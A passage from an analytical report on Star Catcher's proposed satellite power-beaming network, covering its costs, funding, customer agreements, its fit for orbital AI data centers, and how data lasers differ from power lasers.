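| $60,000 | $7,000 | $340,000 | $8 | $6.8 million |
| $60,000 | $1,000 | $100,000 | $2.30 | $2.0 million |

At the top of this range, electricity costs roughly a hundred times what American households pay. Beating that price may still be hard, because a node is also expensive to build and launch.

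The last column of the table comes from comparing a node with the power equipment it would replace. A node that sends out 100 kilowatts of light gives its clients 40 kilowatts of electricity. It would probably sell no more than about half of that on average, because it spends time in shadow and won't always have enough clients within range. It would then replace 20 kilowatts of steady power. If the node also lasts five years, it can cost at most twenty times as much as the equipment for one kilowatt. That sum has to cover construction, launch, operation, a share of the relay satellites and any profit.

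At the current launch price of $7,000 a kilogram, launching a 2.5-tonne node would use up the $17.6 million and leave nothing to build it with. Star Catcher could buy whole rockets instead, but if four nodes fit on a $74 million Falcon 9, launching each one would still cost $18.5 million.

If Starship lowered launch prices to $1,000 a kilogram, launching a 5-tonne node would cost $5 million, or somewhat more because 1,500 kilometers is higher than the orbit NASA's figure assumes. But cheaper launches would also make it cheaper for clients to carry their own panels, which would lower the limit on the node's total cost to $12.8 million. That would leave Star Catcher less than $8 million to build the node and run it for five years. With mass-produced client hardware, the limit would be $2 million, which is less than the cost of the launch.

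The amount of equipment also makes it hard for a node to compete. To get an extra kilowatt each, twenty clients would need about 80 square meters of solar panel in total. A node that replaced those panels would need 400 square meters of lenses, plus lasers, telescopes and radiators. Thin plastic lenses should cost much less per square meter than solar cells, so the node isn't necessarily five times as expensive, but it would still have to be remarkably cheap for its size.

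A node that worked for ten years could cost twice as much and still break even. But Antipov lists durability among the problems Star Catcher has yet to solve, because the equipment would have to work for years in a vacuum and under radiation. Radiation is stronger at 1,500 kilometers than at the altitudes where most clients fly.

### Who could pay more

Equipment that a satellite rarely uses is expensive for each kilowatt-hour it supplies. A radar satellite that needs 5 extra kilowatts for ten minutes a day would use only about 1,500 extra kilowatt-hours in five years. Without beamed power, it would probably carry an extra battery and charge it slowly between uses. If the battery and its electronics weighed 15 kilograms and cost $150,000, the total with launch would be $255,000, or about $170 per kilowatt-hour. Beamed power would cost about the same at eight times the highest price in the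 table.

But such customers would buy very little energy. A thousand of these satellites would use a combined average of 35 kilowatts, less than the full output of one node. At $170 per kilowatt-hour, they would pay $51 million a year, or about $255,000 for each of 200 nodes. Star Catcher would need nodes all around the planet to reach these customers on request, but the nodes could be much smaller than 100 kilowatts.

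Owners of failing satellites might also pay a high price. Suppose half a kilowatt of beamed power would keep an aging satellite in full service for two more years, delaying the purchase of a $10 million replacement. If the owner's cost of capital is 10 percent a year, the delay is worth about $1.7 million, or nearly $200 per kilowatt-hour. This is a one-time sale, and the satellite's other parts have to last as well.

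Rush also told Via Satellite that the network could rescue satellites whose solar arrays had not fully opened. That would work only if enough of the array were exposed, because a beam can't reach folded cells. A satellite with no power also could not turn its panels toward a node.

Some satellites need extra power for only part of their lives. On The Space Show, Rush agreed that satellites with electric thrusters could be a promising market. They may spend months climbing to their working orbit, and more power would give them stronger thrust and get them there sooner. If they bought beamed power for the climb, they would not have to carry extra panels that go unused afterward.

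Military buyers may care more about having power when they need it than about the price of a kilowatt-hour. Rush told SpaceNews that the service could give national security satellites backup power or extra energy to maneuver. But New Space Economy points out that these customers would need to be sure the new power source did not add more fragility than it removed.

The same concern applies to operators who hope to save money by flying smaller panels. They save only if they launch satellites that can't do their full job without the network, and early customers will probably be reluctant to do that while Star Catcher has few nodes and no record of reliable service. If they fly full-size panels as a precaution, beamed power is an added expense, and it has to bring in enough extra revenue to justify its price.

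Paying later has some value of its own. Rush described the service as "a pay-as-you-go network," which would let an operator spend the same or less before launch and buy power once the satellite was earning money. A young company with little capital might accept a higher price per kilowatt-hour in return for paying later. An operator could also wait to see whether customers wanted more images or faster data before paying for the power to provide them.

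Star Catcher would have to share some of these customers with Mantis, the startup that wants to supply power to satellites in eclipse. Mantis has raised money from investors led by Rule 1 Ventures and Montauk Capital, according to Optics & Photonics News.

### The money raised so far

Star Catcher had raised $88 million by May 2026. Via Satellite's *Star Catcher Raises $65M Series A to Fuel In-Orbit Power Grid* (2026) reports that B Capital led the latest round, with Shield Capital and Cerberus Ventures as co-leaders. The company's two announced rounds, of $12.25 million and $65 million, total $77.25 million, and the reports don't explain the other $10.75 million.

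The company grew from about 11 employees in July 2024 to about 40 in May 2026 as its funding increased. According to Ex Terra, the latest round will pay for Protostar and the second mission. The round could not pay for the full network. Even at the table's limit of $17.6 million per node, 200 nodes would cost $3.5 billion, forty times what the company has raised. Ahmad reports that Star Catcher plans to deploy the network in stages and use revenue from the first nodes to help pay for later ones. The first nodes would have to earn money while coverage was still patchy.

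The US government has contributed a little. Washington Technology's *Star Catcher closes $65M Series A round for space grid strategy* (2026) lists a $1.25 million small-business research contract from AFWERX, the US Air Force's innovation office. Rush told Engine in August that the company was now pursuing operational prototypes and "Programs of Record," programs with their own line in the defense budget. These could bring in far more money than research grants.

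SpaceNews reported in May that Star Catcher had $60 million in signed contracts to deliver power in space. iXBT reported the same sum in September, but as a Space Force contract under STRATFI, a program that combines government funding with private investment to develop technology. The two reports may describe different deals, or one of them may be wrong. The difference matters because a development contract helps Star Catcher build its system, while a power contract brings in revenue only if the system works.

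If the $60 million is for power, it would support only the beginning of a network. At $20 per kilowatt-hour, it would buy 3 million kilowatt-hours, as much as three or four nodes could sell in five years.

Star Catcher also claims a pipeline of more than $3 billion in possible sales that it is still pursuing. SpaceNews calls this a "$3 billion pipeline of prospective customers," but Ex Terra and Power Magazine both describe it as "projected annual recurring revenue," which would mean $3 billion every year. Their wording is identical and evidently comes from the company.

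The planned network could hardly earn that much. If it delivered 8 megawatts continuously, it would sell about 70 million kilowatt-hours of electricity a year. To bring in $3 billion from those sales, Star Catcher would have to charge $43 per kilowatt-hour, more than twice the highest break-even price for steady power. If it sold only half its capacity, it would have to charge $86. To fulfill the pipeline, it would therefore need a larger network or customers who pay well above the cost of their own panels, or else many of the deals will never close.

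### What the power purchase agreements commit buyers to

Star Catcher sells its future service through power purchase agreements, which are common in the electricity business on Earth. A wind farm developer, for example, may sign one before construction begins. The buyer promises to take power at an agreed price for a number of years, and the developer can show that promise to lenders. The buyer normally pays only for power it receives, and can usually withdraw if the project misses an agreed deadline.

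Astro Digital, a satellite builder and operator, signed an agreement with the company behind Protostar in September 2025. The company behind Protostar reported six agreements by that November. It had seven in May 2026 and ten by late September, when it also had more than 40 letters of intent. In a letter of intent, a company says it is interested in buying, usually without committing to do so.

iXBT names four of the ten buyers: Astro Digital, Loft Orbital, Starcloud and Aethero. Starcloud plans data centers in orbit, and Aethero makes computers for satellites. Loft Orbital, which hosted the Sextant Alpha test, is also a supplier to Star Catcher, and more power would let it host more equipment for paying customers.

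Astro Digital has described its plans in the most detail. It wants to offer satellites that have more than 10 kilowatts of power but are no larger than its current 1-kilowatt designs, according to New Space Economy. The company says customers would get the power they need "right out of the box," according to Ex Terra's *Astro Digital Signs Power Purchase Agreement with Star Catcher*. At the efficiencies used above, the additional 9 kilowatts would take about 22 kilowatts of laser light, so one node could serve only four such satellites at full power. Panels sized for 1 kilowatt would overheat within minutes under that much light, so Astro Digital would need panels designed for it.

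Star Catcher has not disclosed the price, amount of power, start date or cancellation terms in any of its agreements. If they resemble agreements on Earth, the buyers owe nothing until a node can serve them, and they lose little by signing early. The agreements are better evidence of demand than letters of intent, because both sides have settled some terms. They don't show that anyone has paid for power, or would have to pay if the service started years late. Some of the buyers are startups and may be out of business by then.

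Companies can sign such contracts before they have publicly demonstrated the technology. On September 30, 2026, Virtus Solis, which wants to send solar power from orbit to Earth, announced a 20-year deal with Brae Systems, a computing company. Power Online's *Virtus Solis Signs Landmark 20-Year Space Solar PPA With Brae Systems* puts the supply at 100 megawatts, five times the planned light output of the Star Catcher Network. Virtus Solis doesn't plan its first public demonstration until March 2027.

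That announcement does give a quantity, 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, and calls the deal a "multi-billion-dollar agreement." If the total were $2 billion, the price would be about 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. The same figures for Star Catcher's agreements would show whether its customers expect to pay $10 or $200 per kilowatt-hour. Lenders would also want to know whether buyers must pay for a minimum amount of power, because an agreement without that guarantee would do little to help finance a node.

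## Would AI data centers in orbit need beamed power?

Most large data centers in orbit would have little use for beamed power. Their designers plan to fly many of them in almost constant sunlight, where a satellite's own panels make electricity far more cheaply than a laser can deliver it. Others would pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit and need another source of power there, but their computing would probably bring in too little revenue per kilowatt-hour to cover the cost of a power node. Operators of small satellites that do some computing alongside other work are more likely customers.

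### What companies are building

SpaceX has the largest plans. In June 2026 its chief executive, Elon Musk, presented AI1, a satellite built around a single rack of AI chips. SpaceX's project page, *Starmind*, lists a peak power of 150 kilowatts for the chips, an average of 120 kilowatts, and a wingspan of 70 meters. Musk compared the power to that of one Nvidia GB300 rack, which draws 140 kilowatts, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX's 230-foot-wide orbital AI data center satellite* (2026).

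AI1 is still a design. SpaceX had only shown a video, although the headline of The News International's *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (2026) suggests a launch. According to Tech Times' *SpaceX AI1 Orbital Data Center Bets on Space Power and Cooling* (2026), the company planned to launch two prototypes in early 2027 and to be making satellites and solar cells at a new Texas factory by the end of that year.

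On November 25, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US agency that licenses satellites' use of radio, authorized SpaceX to launch up to a million data-center satellites. They would orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers, according to Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026). The FCC granted only part of the application and deferred the rest (EconoTimes, *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan*, 2026).

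The FCC's authorization is a poor guide to how many satellites SpaceX will launch. Neenan's *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) reports that the company must launch one satellite by November 2033, half a million by November 2038 and the full million by November 2040. Half a million is about 45 times as many satellites as SpaceX has in orbit today. Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026) adds a milestone of 10 percent by 2035, but reports that the FCC did not specify whether SpaceX must launch the full million. SpaceX had asked the FCC to waive deployment deadlines, according to the FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX's Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

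Google is testing components on MVP, a ready-made Planet Labs satellite that launched on the same rocket as Protostar on October 1 and carries four of Google's AI chips. Maxwell reports that the chips can run for about 15 minutes before they have to cool down. Google plans to launch two more satellites next year, and its long-term designs have more than 80 flying in formation. No results from MVP seem to have become public by early December.

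Starcloud, a startup, launched its first satellite in November 2025, carrying one Nvidia data-center chip. Introl's *The Orbital Data Center Race* (2026) reports that the satellite has run Google's Gemma language model and searched satellite images for lifeboats and wildfires. Starcloud has also described an eventual 5-gigawatt data center with solar and cooling panels about 4 kilometers on a side. Starcloud is one of the ten companies that have signed power purchase agreements with Star Catcher, and the only one known to be planning large data centers.

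Another startup, Orbital, plans 100-kilowatt satellites that weigh about two tons each, according to Electronics360. Like AI1, they would run on their own solar panels.

### Where power is scarce

SpaceX describes power on Earth as the limit on growth, while Star Catcher describes the limit as power in orbit. SpaceX promotes orbital computing as the fastest way to expand "given the growing difficulty of finding electrical power sources on Earth." In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), a reply to critics of its application, SpaceX argues that near-constant sunlight and cooling by radiation make orbit the most cost-effective place for data centers. Euwyn Poon, Orbital's chief executive, makes the same case: "Sunlight is constant, cooling is free."

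If they are right, an orbital data center has no power shortage for Star Catcher to solve. A company would pay to launch its computers mainly because electricity was plentiful in orbit. It would lose much of that advantage if it had to buy electricity from another satellite that wasted about 94 percent of the sunlight it collected.

Data centers in space will certainly need a lot of electricity, but AI1 and Orbital's satellites would generate all of theirs on board. Some press coverage assumes that such data centers would need beamed power. *Ces lasers vont tenter leur premier vrai test en orbite* (Rochefort, 2026), an article on the French site Clubic, presents Protostar's test as a possible way past a major obstacle to data centers in space. The article also calls the company behind the test "Sun Catcher," an easy mistake because Google's unrelated program is named Project Suncatcher.

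The power shortage on Earth may also ease. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* finds that it doesn't look like a fundamental limit, because turbine makers could expand and companies could generate their own power with gas, solar panels and batteries, at some extra cost. Orbital data centers would then have to compete with data centers on the ground paying somewhat more for power, which would leave the orbital centers' owners even less money for beamed power.

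### Panels and radiators for 150 kilowatts

A computing satellite needs a large area of solar panels for power and a large radiator for cooling, because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. The formula for the heat a solar panel radiates also applies to a radiator. With both faces open to space and a typical emissivity of 0.9, a radiator at 300 K (27 °C) sheds about 830 watts per square meter, and a hotter one sheds much more. SpaceX is designing AI1's radiator to shed about 1,400 watts per square meter, which by the same formula requires a surface temperature of about 69 °C.

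| For 150 kW of computing | Efficient space cells, radiator at 27 °C | AI1's published design |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per m² of panel | About 400 W | 250 W |
| Panel area | About 370 m² | 600 m² |
| Heat shed per m² of radiator | About 830 W | About 1,400 W |
| Radiator area | About 180 m² | 110 m² |

AI1's panels convert only about 18 percent of sunlight, so SpaceX has evidently chosen cheaper cells and accepted a larger panel area. The company saves radiator area by running the radiator hot. Liquid carries heat from the chips to the radiator, which Musk said would stand "knife-edge to the sun" so that both faces radiate while sunlight strikes only the edge. These figures don't include heat from Earth, which would make a real radiator somewhat less effective.

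The design may still change. In a letter to the FCC in May, SpaceX (2026) listed satellites with a total area of 800 square meters, including 100 for the body and radiator. That leaves about 700 for panels, more than the 600 in the table. SpaceX also gave a mass of 3 tonnes in the letter, but the 70 kilowatts per ton it advertises for AI1 implies little more than 2. Some of these differences may arise because the figures are for different models, since SpaceX's *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S*, part of its application, describes plans for different hardware at different altitudes.

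A data center's radiator limits how much beamed power it could use. If AI1 received enough laser light to double its electricity to 300 kilowatts, it would need more chips and another 110 square meters of radiator to use the extra power. A beam could make up for any shortfall from the solar panels, but it couldn't add much computing to a satellite already shedding as much heat as it can. Star Catcher's offer of two to ten times more power is therefore least useful to satellites that use nearly all their power for computing.

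MVP's chips already stop after about 15 minutes because they get too hot, and more electricity would not help. Planet Labs didn't design the satellite as a data center, however, so a purpose-built one should do better.

### Satellites in almost constant sunlight

A dawn-dusk orbit removes most of the need for outside power. Google plans to use one for Project Suncatcher, according to Forethought, and SpaceX wants to put about half of its satellites in sun-synchronous orbits. Those satellites would be in sunlight more than 99 percent of the time, according to SpaceX's filings as described in Converge Digest's *SpaceX FCC filings outline orbital AI data centers built on optical mesh*.

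That figure looks slightly high for the orbits SpaceX has listed, even if all of them follow the line between day and night. At 575 kilometers, a satellite in such an orbit would spend up to 21 minutes of each lap in Earth's shadow for about three months a year. It would be in sunlight about 95 percent of the year, compared with about 98.5 percent at 985 kilometers.

Beamed power could therefore give a dawn-dusk satellite at most about 5 percent more computing time. An operator could get the same gain from a battery, or forgo it and leave the chips idle during eclipses. A satellite like AI1 would need about 42 kilowatt-hours to keep running at its average power through the longest eclipse at an altitude of 575 kilometers.

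For the rest of the year, the alternative to beamed power would be panels in full sunlight. AI1 would need 375 kilowatts of laser light to make 150 kilowatts of electricity, if 80 percent of the light reached its panels and they converted half of that. This is the full output of almost four power nodes, with about 1,500 square meters of lenses in total. The nodes would replace the power from 600 square meters of ordinary panels, and AI1 would still need some of those panels to receive the beams.

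Besides saving mass, smaller panels would reduce the reflected sunlight that bothers astronomers. SpaceX told the FCC it was testing ways to make its satellites fainter by shading their panels and radiators or turning them away. But the nodes' lenses would also be large objects in orbit, so beamed power might only move the reflections elsewhere. Drag is a minor concern in a dawn-dusk orbit, because panels that face the Sun there meet the thin air edge-on.

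The satellites in Google's formations would fly close enough together for one to easily hit another with a laser. But they would also all be in sunlight or all in shadow at nearly the same time, so one would rarely have power to spare when another needed it.

### Satellites that pass through the dark

The case for beamed power is stronger for the satellites that SpaceX plans to put in orbits tilted about 30 degrees from the equator. The May letter lists up to 599,400 of these and up to 598,720 in sun-synchronous orbits, with a limit of one million in total, so a full fleet would have at least 400,000 satellites in the tilted orbits. Each would pass through Earth's shadow on every orbit, for about 20 to 36 minutes depending on its altitude and the season.

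SpaceX says it chose its orbits to maximize the time its satellites can generate solar power and to meet demand for AI computing. The tilted orbits get less sunlight, so SpaceX must want them for other reasons, one of which may be a lack of room in sun-synchronous orbits. At 575 kilometers, its plan puts about 5,000 satellites in each sun-synchronous ring, or one roughly every 9 kilometers. If many companies want to fly along the line between day and night, some may have to use orbits with less sunlight.

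A satellite that computes all the time needs heavy batteries to keep running in the dark. During a 36-minute eclipse, AI1 would use 72 kilowatt-hours at its average power, about as much as an electric car's battery holds. If each eclipse used only a quarter of the batteries' capacity, to make them last, the satellite would need 288 kilowatt-hours of batteries. These would weigh perhaps one and a half to two tonnes, and the satellite is supposed to weigh three. It would also need about 60 percent more solar panel area to recharge them.

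Star Catcher could offer to replace those batteries, but keeping one satellite running would take 300 kilowatts of laser light, the full output of three nodes. For much of a long eclipse, the nodes in range would also be in shadow, so Star Catcher would have to use its relay satellites, which would deliver only about 1 percent of the sunlight they collected.

SpaceX has a simpler plan, to move the work to satellites that have power. According to Converge Digest, the tilted orbits are meant for load balancing, with computing jobs shifting between satellites as power and demand change. A user's question and the answer are small amounts of data, so the network of laser links can carry them to a sunlit satellite using a tiny fraction of the energy that the chips need.

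Moving work suits requests that one satellite can answer alone. It suits training less well, because thousands of chips have to work together for months and a satellite that went dark would hold up the rest. But training in orbit has other problems. Maxwell reports that Google's chips would probably make too many errors from radiation for very large training runs, although they should be reliable enough to answer users' requests.

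SpaceWar quotes SpaceX's application as reserving some orbits for "workloads requiring constant compute" and others for "peaks in demand." This division makes sense for computing, because satellites in constant sunlight can take the steady work and satellites in tilted orbits can add capacity whenever they are in the sun. SpaceWar speculates that it makes more sense for a network that generates power, because demand for computing doesn't follow the line between day and night. SpaceX's filings describe its laser links as carrying data, so they only weakly support the idea of a hidden power network.

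### What a kilowatt-hour is worth to a data center

Moving the work elsewhere still leaves the chips in Earth's shadow idle. On an orbit with 36-minute eclipses, a satellite without batteries would leave its chips idle for more than a third of the time. Beamed power could in principle get 60 percent more computing from the same hardware, and the owner should pay no more for that power than the chips can earn with it.

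A GB300 rack contains 72 AI chips. Suppose that each one rents for $4 an hour:

Income per hour: 72 × $4 = $288

Electricity used per hour: 120 kWh

Income per kilowatt-hour: $288 / 120 = $2.40

At any price above $2.40 per kilowatt-hour, the owner would do better to leave the chips idle. That price is near the bottom of the $2 to $20 range that other satellites could pay for steady power. A node that sold an average of 20 kilowatts for five years at $2.40 would bring in about $2.1 million, but launching a 5-tonne node would cost $5 million even at NASA's assumed price for Starship.

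The result depends on the rental price, which varies with the chip and the market. At $10 an hour, the ceiling rises to $6 per kilowatt-hour and the node's income to about $5.3 million. That would roughly pay for the launch but leave almost nothing to build the node. Unlike a radar satellite that needs power for ten minutes a day, a data center uses a lot of electricity and earns only a few dollars from each kilowatt-hour.

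Data centers in constant sunlight would pay even less for beamed power, because their own power should be cheap. If AI1 weighs 3 tonnes, the whole satellite, including its computers, comes to 20 kilograms per kilowatt. If half of that is power equipment, launching it at today's rideshare price of $7,000 a kilogram would add about $1.60 to the cost of each kilowatt-hour over five years. At $1,000 a kilogram, it would add 23 cents. The panels would add to the cost too, but SpaceX plans to make them in very large numbers in its own factory.

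TechSpot reports that SpaceX is relying on Starship to carry all the panels, radiators and chips. If Starship becomes cheap enough to launch data centers by the thousand, extra panels will be cheap to launch too.

### The difference in scale

Even if the price were right, the planned Star Catcher Network would be too small to power a data-center industry. Its 200 nodes would send out about 20 megawatts of light, which would give clients about 8 megawatts of electricity after losses. That is enough to run 53 satellites of AI1's size at peak power. Even without losses, the network could run only about 130.

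Large AI data centers on Earth draw hundreds of megawatts or more. Matching a 300-megawatt data center would take 2,500 AI1 satellites running at average power, and supplying those satellites by laser would take about 7,500 power nodes at full output. Starcloud's proposed 5-gigawatt data center would use more than 600 times the electricity that the whole Star Catcher Network could deliver.

SpaceX's full fleet of a million satellites would use 120 gigawatts on average, about 15,000 times what the network could deliver. SpaceX may never launch more than a small part of that fleet, but 7,000 AI1 satellites would use 840 megawatts, as much as Star Catcher expected all satellites in low Earth orbit to need by 2030. In both cases, the satellites would generate most of that power themselves.

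### Which computing satellites might buy power

Large satellites might still buy power for short peaks. AI1's chips use 120 kilowatts on average and 150 at peak, so SpaceX could leave out 120 square meters of panel and buy the last 30 kilowatts when needed. Supplying that extra power to one satellite would take up three quarters of a node's output. The radiator would still have to cope with the peak, and a battery could supply the extra power more simply, since ten minutes at 30 kilowatts takes only 5 kilowatt-hours.

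As its solar panels wear, an orbital data center would have less reason to buy expensive beamed power than a working communications satellite would. With panels down to 90 percent of their original output, it could run 90 percent of its chips, or its builder could fit 10 percent more panel at the start. The chips also lose value with age. Google expects its satellites to last about five years, by which time newer chips would probably do much more work with the same electricity.

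Owners of small satellites that compute as part of another job have better reasons to buy beamed power. An Earth-observation satellite might use AI to find a wildfire in its own images and send down a warning within minutes, instead of waiting to transmit every picture. Its owner chooses the orbit for the view of the ground, and that orbit often passes through Earth's shadow on every lap. The warning might be worth far more than the rent on a chip, so the owner could pay far more than $2.40 per kilowatt-hour.

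Star Catcher's design also suits the amount of power needed. A satellite with one AI chip might need about an extra kilowatt, and a full-size node could supply that to about 40 such satellites at once. If the chip ran for only 10 or 15 minutes at a time, as MVP's do, the satellite could absorb much of the heat and shed it later through a small radiator. The owner of a new satellite could meet the same need with a slightly larger battery, so the best prospects are satellites already in orbit that have a capable chip but too little power to run it as often as their owners would like.

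Some of Star Catcher's known customers, such as Loft Orbital and Aethero, fit this description better than SpaceX or Google do. Starcloud's first satellite, with its single chip, is also about the right size. Starcloud hasn't said how much power it agreed to buy or for which satellites, but the agreement makes much more sense for a few small early spacecraft than for the 5-gigawatt data center it eventually wants to build.

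## How do lasers that carry data differ from lasers that carry power?

A data laser can lose almost all its light on the way and still work, because the receiver only has to detect a signal, whereas a power laser has to deliver a large share of its energy. A laser link between satellites therefore needs only a few watts and a small telescope, while a power node would need kilowatts and much larger optics.

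Lasers that carry data are easy to confuse with lasers that carry power because orbital data centers would use lasers to exchange data. SpaceX also already runs thousands of laser links between its Starlink internet satellites, and Leong's headline could bring those to mind. The vocabulary overlaps too, since SpaceX writes that its AI1 satellite "beams back data via high-bandwidth lasers," and Star Catcher talks about beaming power.

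### One watt across 1,000 kilometers

Take a 1-watt laser with a wavelength of 1,550 nanometers, and put a telescope 10 centimeters wide at each end of a 1,000-kilometer link. That is a typical size for laser communication, according to SPIE's *The transformative technology of laser/free-space optical communications*. The usual formula for the spot gives:

Width of the spot: 2.44 × 1.55 µm × 1,000 km / 10 cm = 38 m

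Share of the light caught: (0.10 m / 38 m)² = 7 millionths

Power received: 7 microwatts

Photons received: 7 × 10⁻⁶ W / 1.28 × 10⁻¹⁹ J = 55 trillion a second

Photons per bit at 10 gigabits a second: about 5,500

A receiver needs far fewer photons than that. In a simple laser link, the laser is on for a 1 and off for a 0, and the receiver needs enough photons to tell the two apart reliably. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher, puts the requirement at about 71 photons per bit. A denser way of coding the data needs about 196.

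The example ignores losses in the optics and assumes the light is spread evenly over the spot, although the center is brighter. These two simplifications roughly cancel. The Google team calculates that a 5-watt laser would deliver at best 1.6 microwatts over 5,000 kilometers, which scales to about 8 microwatts for 1 watt over 1,000 kilometers. Amazon (2023) reported that two of its prototype satellites held a link of 100 gigabits a second over nearly 1,000 kilometers.

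Seven microwatts is far too little to power a satellite. A solar cell that converted half of it to electricity would produce about 110 joules in a year, which a 1,500-watt satellite uses in less than a tenth of a second. To deliver a kilowatt of electricity through the same two telescopes, the laser would have to emit nearly 300 megawatts of light.

A data receiver can work with so little light because its electronics amplify the signal, using electricity from the satellite's solar panels. Amplification can't help a power receiver, because the extra energy would have to come from the satellite that the beam is supposed to supply.

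### How the equipment differs

The table compares a typical laser link with a power beam from one of Star Catcher's planned nodes. Star Catcher hasn't published the size of its telescopes, so the power column is based on an assumed telescope width of one meter and an assumed wavelength of 850 nanometers.

| | Laser link | Power beam |
|---|---|---|
| Laser power | About 1 to 5 W | Kilowatts per client, about 100 kW per node |
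| Transmitting telescope | About 10 cm | About 1 m |
| Spot at 1,000 km | 38 m | 2 m |
| Receiver | Small telescope and a tiny detector | Several square meters of solar panel |
| Wavelength | Around 1,550 nm | Chosen to suit the client's solar cells |
| Aiming error that puts the receiver at the edge of the spot | 19 microradians | 1 microradian |
| Result of a brief miss | Data arrive late | Energy is lost |

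Data lasers and power lasers need different receivers. At 10 gigabits a second, each bit lasts a tenth of a billionth of a second, and only a very small detector can respond that fast. A telescope gathers the light and focuses it onto the detector. A solar cell several centimeters wide responds much too slowly to receive data at that rate, but it is large enough to catch a powerful beam.

Lasers that carry data commonly use wavelengths around 1,550 nanometers because the fiber-optic industry already makes lasers, amplifiers and detectors for them. Ordinary solar panels make almost no electricity from this light alone, because silicon hardly absorbs it and a triple-junction cell needs a different color of light for each of its three layers.

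A miss also matters much less when a laser carries data. Starlink's lasers made about 266,000 new connections a day in early 2024, according to TechSpot's *Starlink satellites exchange petabytes of data per day through space laser links*. When a connection breaks, SpaceX can reroute the traffic within milliseconds, and the sender can resend anything that got lost. When a power beam misses the panel, that energy is lost. The power node has to use more energy to replace it, and the client has to run on its battery in the meantime.

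### Which tracking methods carry over

Lasers that carry data and lasers that carry power use much of the same aiming technology. Both kinds of transmitter have to predict where the other satellite will be, turn toward it, aim slightly ahead and cancel vibration. One design by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues needs a pointing accuracy of about 1 microradian, which they consider well within what commercial laser terminals have demonstrated. A power node would need roughly the same accuracy at 1,000 kilometers, so experience with laser links is better evidence than Turyshev's simulations that a satellite can aim this well. But those terminals steer small, light telescopes. A power node's telescope would be ten times as wide and far heavier, and the node would also have to keep a large array of lenses pointed at the Sun.

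Some satellites aim by turning their whole body. *A 200 gigabit laser link beamed from a tissue box sized satellite* (Rojas, 2026) describes a NASA payload that had no steerable parts and sent data to the ground this way at 200 gigabits a second. The method could handle Protostar's coarse aiming, since Protostar has only one cubesat to follow, but it wouldn't suit a power node with 40 clients in different directions.

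Other terminals have a telescope that pivots. The terminal that flew around the Moon on NASA's Artemis II has a 4-inch (10-centimeter) telescope that turns on two axes, according to MIT's *Lincoln Laboratory laser communications terminal launches on historic Artemis II moon mission*. A power node could use the same arrangement, with a much larger telescope for each beam.

The hardest feature of a data link to copy in a power link is the guidance each terminal gets from its partner. Both ends of a two-way laser link send a beam, so each can lock onto the other's and continuously correct its aim. An ordinary solar panel sends no beam back. The client could report its panel's output by radio, but this would help the node correct its aim only once its beam had reached the panel.

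A client that already had a laser terminal could solve this problem. The node could lock onto the terminal, then aim its power beam at the panels a few meters away, if it knew the satellite's shape and which way it was facing. Starcloud, one of Star Catcher's customers, has ordered more than 50 laser terminals from SpaceX, two for each of more than 25 satellites, according to 01net's *Starcloud to Integrate SpaceX's Starlink Mini Lasers Into Its Orbital Data Center*. Starcloud bought them to exchange data, and neither company seems to have proposed using them to guide a power beam.

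### How SpaceX would connect its data centers

Each current Starlink satellite has three lasers that run at up to 200 gigabits a second, according to Starlink's *Satellite Technology*. The next version, V3, has six lasers at 400 gigabits a second each, or 2.4 terabits a second in total, as Converge Digest's *Starlink V3 Boosts Per-Satellite Downlink Capacity to 1 Tbps* (2026) reports. SpaceX has tried the V3 lasers in orbit, and said in August that it had connected every V3 satellite from its latest Starship test through every laser link, according to the British broadband site ISPreview.

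SpaceX has explained how AI1 satellites would connect, but not how fast the links would carry data. It told the FCC in filings that laser links would be the data centers' main network, Converge Digest reports. The links would connect satellites at the same or different altitudes and pass traffic for Earth to Starlink satellites, which would send it down. This may be why an AI1 satellite doesn't need the large antennas that a Starlink satellite uses to serve customers on the ground. A SpaceX engineer said the lack of these antennas was one reason AI1 is the simpler design, according to TechSpot.

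Starcloud's links will be slower, since the terminals it ordered carry up to 25 gigabits a second over as much as 4,000 kilometers. Starcloud's chief executive, Philip Johnston, considers that substantial for a 200-kilowatt satellite, according to ISS Tracker's *Starcloud orders Starlink lasers for orbital data center network*.

He is right about answering users' requests. If a satellite's chips wrote a million words a second, the text would take up about 50 megabits a second, or 0.2 percent of one such link. Pictures and video need more, but the satellite still sends only the finished result, and the much heavier traffic between its chips stays on board. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a design for such a satellite. It moves 800 gigabits a second between neighboring panels over half a meter of copper, so it needs no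 laser links to other satellites for that work.

### Why training needs so much more

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, over many rounds. In a common method, each group of chips has a full copy of the model and processes different examples. By the end of a round, each group has calculated a correction for every parameter. The groups must combine their corrections before the next round starts, or their copies of the model will drift apart.

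Suppose each satellite holds one copy of a model with a trillion parameters. If the correction to each parameter takes two bytes, a satellite has to send at least 16 terabits after every round. The table shows how long that takes, and how much time it adds to a training run of 100,000 rounds if the chips wait for each transfer.

| Connection | Time per round | Total wait |
|---|---|---|
| Starcloud's terminal, 25 gigabits a second | 11 minutes | 2 years |
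| One V3 laser, 400 gigabits a second | 40 seconds | 46 days |
| Google's goal, 10 terabits a second | 1.6 seconds | 2 days |

Engineers can hide some of the delay by sending the first corrections while the chips calculate the rest. But the table also assumes that a whole copy of the model fits on one satellite. If engineers have to split a copy among several satellites, the chips must exchange intermediate results many times within each round. For these exchanges, Google's data centers on the ground connect each chip at hundreds of gigabits a second. If each of the 72 chips in a satellite like AI1 needed 300 gigabits a second to chips elsewhere, the satellite would need about 22 terabits a second, nine times the total capacity of V3's six lasers.

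Researchers are also developing training methods that communicate less often. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention such methods as a way to cope with network faults. These methods could also make slower links more useful. Training in the usual way would require much faster links than any satellite has today.

### Google's tight formation

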